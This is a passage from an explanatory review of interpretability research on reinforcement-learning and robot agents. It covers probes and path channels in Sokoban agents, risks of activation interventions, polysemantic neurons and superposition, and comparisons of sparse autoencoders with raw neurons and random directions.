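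For each concept, they trained a linear probe to predict its value from the 32 activations at a square. The probe has only 160 weights, five for each channel, so it has little capacity to compute a plan itself. It predicted far better than a similar probe given the board instead of the activations. Adding the activations at the eight neighbouring positions barely improved its predictions, which suggests that the network stores each square's information at the matching position.

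To find out whether the agent uses this information, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, across 200 levels of each type. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

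| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked better than the random vectors in every layer, and the agent's decoded plan changed along with its route. In most cases, though, the random vectors also sent the agent the long way in about 30 per cent of levels, so the 56 per cent success rate for boxes in the first layer is less impressive than it would look without this control.

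Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of a similar agent and could read its planned moves directly from many of them, without probes. For instance, high activity at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. They labelled 59 path channels, of which 20 concern boxes, 10 concern the agent and 29 combine several directions.

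Recorded frames alone would give a poor idea of these channels. The patch under a channel's highest activation may show only bare floor, and the common feature of the top patches is a push that happens several moves later. When the researchers predicted the channels' activity from the positions of floor, boxes, targets and the agent, the correlation stayed below 20 per cent. Adding the future moves raised it to 66.4 per cent for the box channels.

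To test the path channels, the researchers erased what each channel had stored from earlier steps and recomputed its activation from the observation. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Because the path channels outnumber the others, the researchers also tested a random 37 of them, which still cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

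They then tried to make the agent take a different action of their choice, using 10,000 recorded steps.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box moves, using a probe | 82.5% |
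| Agent moves, using a probe | 20.7% |

The two highest-scoring channels pass the next move on to the output, so an edit there is almost certain to succeed. Their scores therefore provide little evidence about longer plans. The agent channels scored lower because they only matter when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers did not restrict the test to those steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a probe also puts weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, which would explain why editing along the probe's vector works less well. In the earlier study, probe vectors redirected the agent in more than 90 per cent of the levels that tested the agent's own route. The two results do not conflict, because the earlier study used a different agent and hand-made levels, and continued the edits over many steps.

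Some interventions tested how the plan forms. When a planned route runs into a wall, the path channel becomes negative there, and the negative activity spreads back along the route and erases it. The researchers made these negative values positive in cases from 512 levels. The neighbouring part of the plan then survived in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels that hold moves more than about ten steps ahead, and in 48.9 per cent for channels that hold nearer moves.

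The researchers can explain the apparent redundancy of having several channels for each direction. One box may now need to move right across a square, and another may need to move down across it later, so the network stores near and distant moves separately. Extra channels also let a plan spread faster, because each convolution moves information by only one square. Two channels with the same label can therefore have different roles, and removing one may make the agent perform worse only in levels where it needs that channel.

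This understanding also made it possible to improve the agent, not just damage it. On boards much larger than the 10×10 training boards, activity in the path channels faded before a long plan was complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels up to 25×25 squares, whereas before the change it failed above 15×15. A factor of 1.4 was too large on one 40×40 level, where the plan got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere became chaotic.

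The researchers found similar channels in four more networks trained from different random starts, but all five networks share the same design and play the same game, Sokoban. Planning ahead is unusually important in Sokoban, and these networks have memory in which to store a plan. The results do not show that the Atari or CoinRun networks, which have no memory, contain similar features.

### Edits that put the network in an unfamiliar state

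An intervention can also change behaviour for a reason that has nothing to do with the feature. Suppose a neuron's activity *a* always lies between 4 and 6 during play, and a later unit computes

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - a)$$

In normal play, *u* is always zero. Setting *a* to zero raises *u* to 3, which sends the rest of the network a signal that never occurred in training. If the agent then fails, the cause may be this new signal rather than the loss of what *a* represents. The random vectors that redirected the Sokoban agent show that later layers can react strongly to a meaningless disturbance.

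Projecting out a direction carries a similar risk if the direction mixes several channels. With *v* = (0.8, 0.6), projection changes the activations (1, 2) to (−0.6, 0.8), but a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The CoinRun edits largely avoided this problem because their directions were close to single channels.

Researchers can intervene more gently by replacing an activation with its average, copying it from another frame, or recomputing it without stored information, as in the Sokoban study. Each method keeps a single channel closer to its normal range, but the combination of channels may still be unusual. In the maze experiment, for example, the 11 copied channels came from one maze and the other 117 from another, so the two sets could encode different wall positions. This mismatch might account for some of the 11 per cent of actions that changed when the cheese was in the same place.

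Averaging can also disrupt a network too much to show what a feature means. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state at the start of each step with its average, their agent solved no levels. Like Norton's removal of every active neuron from the Pong agents, this shows only that the network depends on the part that was changed. The CoinRun edit is more convincing because the agent kept its other abilities and failed in the way expected if the feature's label was right.

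### What a successful edit leaves undecided

Even a clean result does not establish which property of an object activates a feature. A detector of grey, round shapes would also help the agent avoid buzzsaws, and removing it would produce the same collisions. The edit shows that the agent uses the buzzsaw feature to avoid buzzsaws, but the feature once responded to the agent's own body, so "buzzsaw" may be too narrow a description of what it detects.

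To find out, researchers would have to change the picture as well as the network. They could place a harmless grey disc on the path and watch the original and edited agents. If the original agent jumped over the disc and the edited agent ran through it, the feature would be responding to something that the disc and the buzzsaw share. Researchers could test the submarine neuron in Seaquest the same way, by moving the player's submarine or replacing it with an enemy one and comparing the agent's moves with and without the neuron.

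## Neurons that respond to several things, and other units of explanation

Replacing a buzzsaw with a grey disc would show how broad a feature is, but not whether it also responds to something that looks nothing like a buzzsaw. A neuron that responds to two or more unrelated things is polysemantic, and any single name for it will sometimes be wrong. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, in which both things must activate the neuron strongly and changing those activations must affect the behaviour connected with each. Game frames alone cannot establish this, so most examples from agents meet only the looser definition.

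Whether a channel counts as polysemantic also depends on which things a person considers unrelated. The Heist channels that were active for three keys and a gem look polysemantic if we expect a separate detector for each object, but not if we group all four as "the next thing to collect".

### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own pattern of activity, and the patterns share neurons. Let *c*, *b* and *e* measure how clearly a patch of screen shows a coin, a buzzsaw and an enemy, each from 0 to 1, and let two neurons compute

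$$n_1 = c + e, \qquad n_2 = b + e$$

Three later units can then recover the objects:

$$\text{coin} = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 - n_2), \quad \text{buzzsaw} = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 - n_1), \quad \text{enemy} = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1)$$

| In view | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | Coin unit | Buzzsaw unit | Enemy unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Enemy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
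| Coin and buzzsaw | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both neurons are polysemantic. One responds to coins and enemies, and the other responds to buzzsaws and enemies. Later units can distinguish the three objects when only one is in view, but a coin and a buzzsaw together activate both neurons, just as an enemy does. If coins and buzzsaws rarely appear together, this confusion has little effect on the agent's performance, and two neurons are enough to represent three objects.

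Suppose a researcher synthesises an input to maximise the first neuron's activation. If the receptive field has room for two objects, the search will produce a coin and an enemy together, because this gives an activation of 2, while either object alone gives 1. If there is room for only one, the search will end at a coin or an enemy, depending on the starting noise, and someone who ran it once and got a coin might call the neuron a coin detector. Maximising *n*₁ − *n*₂ would work better. The enemy terms cancel, which leaves *c* − *b*, so adding an enemy would not increase the value. This is why researchers look for directions as well as single neurons.

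A shortage of neurons may not be the only reason that some neurons respond to several things. In Norton's Pong agents with frozen filters, most of the 64 neurons in the first fully connected layer were idle. All information about the ball and paddles had to pass through the few active neurons, so some of them probably carried several kinds. Similar agents used 19 to 26 neurons in Breakout and about 42 in Space Invaders. Norton also varied the width of the layer and concluded that the number of active neurons depends on the game and is not a fixed share of the layer.

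### One filter with two meanings

The position-by-position display of game frames showed that CoinRun's coin direction also responds to the speed squares in the top left corner. The response is strong when the horizontal speed square is white, which means the agent is moving right at full speed.

A convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, so the filter detects both coins and white squares at every position. Coins never appear in the left half of the view, however, so position can distinguish the two. By the end of the convolutional layers, pooling has reduced each channel to a 4×4 grid, and each fully connected unit has a separate weight for each cell. One unit can therefore respond to coins by relying on the cells to the right, while another responds to speed by relying on the top left cell.

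An image classifier could not use position to tell whether a filter that responds to both dogs and cars was responding to a dog or a car, because either can appear almost anywhere in a photograph. Position carries some information in photographs, since the sky is usually at the top, but much less than in a game that shows its speed display in the same place in every frame.

The filter may respond to only one simple pattern. At this resolution, a coin and a white square could both look like a small bright patch with a sharp border. The filter would then detect a single pattern that has two meanings in the game. A synthesised input could not reveal these two meanings, because the filter responds most strongly to the same pattern at every position.

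Because of this double role, removing the coin direction from the whole layer would also remove some information about speed, and the agent might then fail because it mistimed its jumps. Removing the direction everywhere except the top left corner would be a fairer test of whether the agent uses the feature to find coins.

### Whether single channels are enough

In CoinRun's layer 2b, NMF found directions close to single channels, although it could have combined any of the 32. This is evidence against needing new units of explanation, at least in that layer. The ReLU may be part of the reason, because it acts on each channel separately, so a feature on its own channel has its own threshold.

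But the result does not show that each channel has one meaning. In the two-neuron example, the objects produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With two directions, the only exact NMF solution, apart from scale and order, is the two neurons themselves. The directions then line up perfectly with single neurons, even though both neurons are polysemantic. The CoinRun researchers looked for 16 directions among 32 channels, so their analysis could not have revealed more features than channels.

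The hand-written labels are more direct evidence. Twelve of the 16 directions had labels that named one kind of thing, although one of these was the coin direction. Single channels are therefore a reasonable place to start in this layer, provided researchers check each one at every position and over its whole range of activation.

| Unit | What it consists of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | one channel | may respond to several things, or share one thing with other channels |
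| Direction | a weighted combination of channels | NMF may miss features in superposition; a probe needs labels |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | one of a large set of directions, of which few are active at once | rebuilds the activations only approximately |
| Cluster | a group of similar activation vectors, each from a whole frame | describes a situation, not what detects it |

### How a sparse autoencoder works

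A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Let *x* be the *d* activations at one position of a layer. An encoder turns them into *m* feature values, usually with *m* much larger than *d*, and a decoder rebuilds *x* from these:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

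Each column of the decoder matrix is the direction of one feature. Training uses no labels and minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises feature activity. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the autoencoder has three directions of length 1, namely (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild the enemy's activations, (1, 1), from the first two directions with a total feature activity of 2, or from the third alone with an activity of about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the single enemy feature, which NMF with two directions could not find. But a coin and a buzzsaw together also produce (1, 1), so the autoencoder cannot distinguish them from an enemy, and the enemy feature would be active for them too.

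If the penalty depended only on the features' values, training could halve a feature's value and double the length of its direction, which would halve that feature's penalty without changing the rebuilt vector. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* by multiplying each value in the penalty by the length of its direction.

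Rebuilding errors could also spoil an intervention, because replacing *x* with its approximation may change the network's output before anyone has edited a feature. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, add the error back after changing the chosen feature value. If *f′* is the edited list of values, the network receives

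$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f)$$

The only change is along the edited feature's direction, and without an edit the network behaves exactly as before.

The features can still mislead someone who looks at only a few examples. Stevens and colleagues trained autoencoders on two transformer image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They searched DINOv2's features for one that responded to Brazilian scenes and found a candidate, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps.

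### Splitting a neuron into parts

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids reconstruction errors by dividing the neuron's own weights among subunits. It collects the inputs that activate the neuron most and records how much each unit in the preceding layer contributed to each activation. It then groups the inputs by these contributions, on the assumption that unrelated things activate the neuron through different units. Each group gets a subunit with its share of the weights.

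Suppose a neuron has weights of 1, 1 and 0.4 on channels for yellow discs, white trails and dark edges. Coins activate it through the first and third channels, and enemies through the second and third. The method could split the weights as follows:

| | Yellow disc | White trail | Dark edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Coin subunit | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Enemy subunit | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

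The two subunits add up to the original neuron's sum for every input, so the network's output does not change. Bağcı and colleagues report that the subunits are at least competitive with units from other methods in how consistently each responds to one concept. They tested several image models, including DINOv2, and the method also applies to convolutional layers.

Its weakness is that it starts from the strongest activations, so it may create no subunit for things that activate the neuron more weakly.

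The method could help explain why CoinRun's coin direction responds to both coins and white squares. If they activate it through different channels of layer 2a, the contributions should form two groups. If they activate it through the same channels, this would support the idea that the direction detects a single visual pattern.

### Sparse autoencoders on a game-playing transformer

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets according to one of two hidden rules. The agent learns which rule is in force only from whether the game accepts its moves. It is a six-layer transformer that receives a list of objects and their properties instead of pixels.

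For each concept, such as "the agent chose a star", they selected the features that, when active, correctly indicated the concept at least 80 per cent of the time. They then measured how often at least one of these features was active when the concept was present. On 10,000 held-out samples, this rate averaged 78.5 per cent for shapes and 100 per cent for buckets.

The result for buckets is less impressive than it looks. When at least one of the features selected for a bucket was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51.3 per cent of the time. Each feature may make few errors, but the errors add up across a large group. The autoencoder's training objective also included a term for predicting the agent's action scores, so features for the chosen bucket are not surprising. Tan and colleagues report no comparison with raw neurons or random directions, so it is unclear whether the autoencoder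 was needed.

### Comparisons with raw neurons and random directions

Ahmed and colleagues made that comparison on three robot policies, OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA and π0.5, all large transformers that receive camera images and a written instruction. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and used one set of recordings to match features to concepts. A match counted only if it passed again on held-out recordings. There, the concept had to be true at least 90 per cent of the time when the feature was active, and the feature had to be active in at least 5 per cent of the concept's cases. The feature also had to activate at least 50 times, across at least five episodes.

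They applied the same rule to raw coordinates (the individual numbers in a layer's activation vector) and to random directions. The table shows how many concepts they named using each kind of unit. For LingBot-VLA, the pairs for autoencoder features come from two training runs, and those for raw coordinates come from counting high and low values separately.

| Policy and setting | Autoencoder features | Raw coordinates | Random directions |
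|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot (74 concepts) | 37, 39 | 29, 22 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell (74 concepts) | 16, 23 | 12, 14 | 12 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 42–53 per task | 13–16 | 8–11 |
| π0.5, real robot at a stove, end of instruction | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Same robot and task, action network, first step | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Same robot and task, action network, concepts true throughout an action | 22 | 23 | 21 |

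On OpenVLA, no raw coordinates, neurons or random directions matched a named concept on held-out recordings, while some of the autoencoder's features still matched concepts for both the robot's state and its upcoming actions. When the researchers shuffled the concept labels, no matches held up on LingBot-VLA or the real robot, so the features' success is unlikely to be due to chance.

The advantage was largest for information about the robot's state, and it disappeared in parts of the network that output the movement. In the last row, even random directions matched 21 named concepts. Some information there is so widespread that almost any unit picks it up, so we learn little about a unit by finding a named feature in it.

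The 5 per cent threshold is also low, so a feature can be labelled "bowl grasped" even if it is inactive during most grasps. On the real robot, supervised probes could decode every concept from the full activation vectors, so researchers who already know which concepts they are looking for may not need an autoencoder.

Ahmed and colleagues then held single features at a high value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. Random directions never raised that share by more than 8 percentage points. In π0.5, activating features had the opposite effect to the one their names suggested. For example, activating the feature for movement along +*x* cut the share of such steps from 36 to 6 per cent. Directions found by supervised probes also had reversed effects, so the names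 still predicted when the features were active, but not what activating them would do.

These results are only indirect evidence about convolutional agents. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters, while the Atari network has fewer than two million. A transformer's layers also add their outputs to a shared vector, and no ReLU ties a feature to one coordinate of that vector. Raw coordinates may therefore be a weaker baseline there than channels are in CoinRun. But OpenVLA's feed-forward neurons do have a nonlinearity, and they failed too.

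### Clusters of whole activation vectors

A cluster groups frames that produce similar activity across a whole layer. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (2024), Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal used clusters as the unit of explanation for convolutional IMPALA agents trained with PPO on Procgen games. They added a module that maps each frame's activation vector to a point on a plane and assigns it to one of eight clusters. The module trains along with the agent, which receives the cluster number as an additional input. Scores stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

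In Ninja, where the player jumps across ledges to reach a mushroom, the clusters corresponded to stages of play, such as preparing to jump to a higher ledge. Fifteen people watched clips grouped by cluster and rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 5, including that the clips in a cluster consistently showed the same skill. Each person judged two of three games, and the average scores ranged from 4.10 to 4.50. Comparing these scores with ratings of clips grouped at random, or by the player's position on the screen, would show how much the clustering contributed to them.

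The clusters exposed one of the agent's mistakes. The agent entered the cluster for approaching the mushroom when the wall at the right edge came into view, whether or not a mushroom was visible. In one episode with no mushroom in view, it walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time and stayed in that cluster.

The module also helped create the clusters it found. Its training makes them denser, while a two-dimensional map of an ordinary PPO agent's activations showed no clear clusters. The results therefore apply more to agents trained with the module than to ordinary ones. Clusters can have several meanings too, and Zhang and colleagues gave two interpretations of one of the eight clusters in Ninja. Clusters also cannot replace neurons or directions for finding which part of the network detects an object.

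### Doubts about how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a large network, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect measures. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the measures in SAEBench, a standard collection for language models, and concluded that two should not be used. One measures whether removing features can correct a misleading association, and the other measures whether removing features damages one concept without affecting others. At some settings, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained longer.

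Other measures often failed to distinguish similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants from three random starts each, and only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants. Four of the seven assessed how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations, which does not show whether its features mean anything. The most reliable measure of meaning tested how well a few features can identify a known concept, using 113 datasets, up from five in an older version.

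Small differences between autoencoders are therefore weak evidence, but the gap on π0.5 is larger, at 42–53 named concepts versus 13–16. Random variation between training runs also seems manageable, since two autoencoders trained on OpenVLA from different starting points shared 81 to 83 per cent of their named features.

A more serious objection is that features may respond only to particular recordings. In an earlier 2026 study of robot policies, Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 on OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues reply that the earlier study averaged all of a frame's activation vectors before training the autoencoder, and that the people who named its features had inspected the same episodes. Their own features kept their names on new starting positions and a new task. This shows that general features exist, but a count of named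 concepts leaves out any feature whose meaning isn't on the researchers' list.

Games make some of these problems easier because the program stores the position of every object. One could apply the held-out naming rule to layer 2b of the CoinRun agent, using labels from the game, and compare the 32 channels with NMF directions, autoencoder features and random directions. If most channels have one meaning, channels and autoencoder features should do about equally well. If superposition is common, autoencoder features should identify objects that no single channel does. None of these autoencoder studies used a convolutional game-playing agent, so it is still unclear whether channels or autoencoder features are the better choice for such agents.
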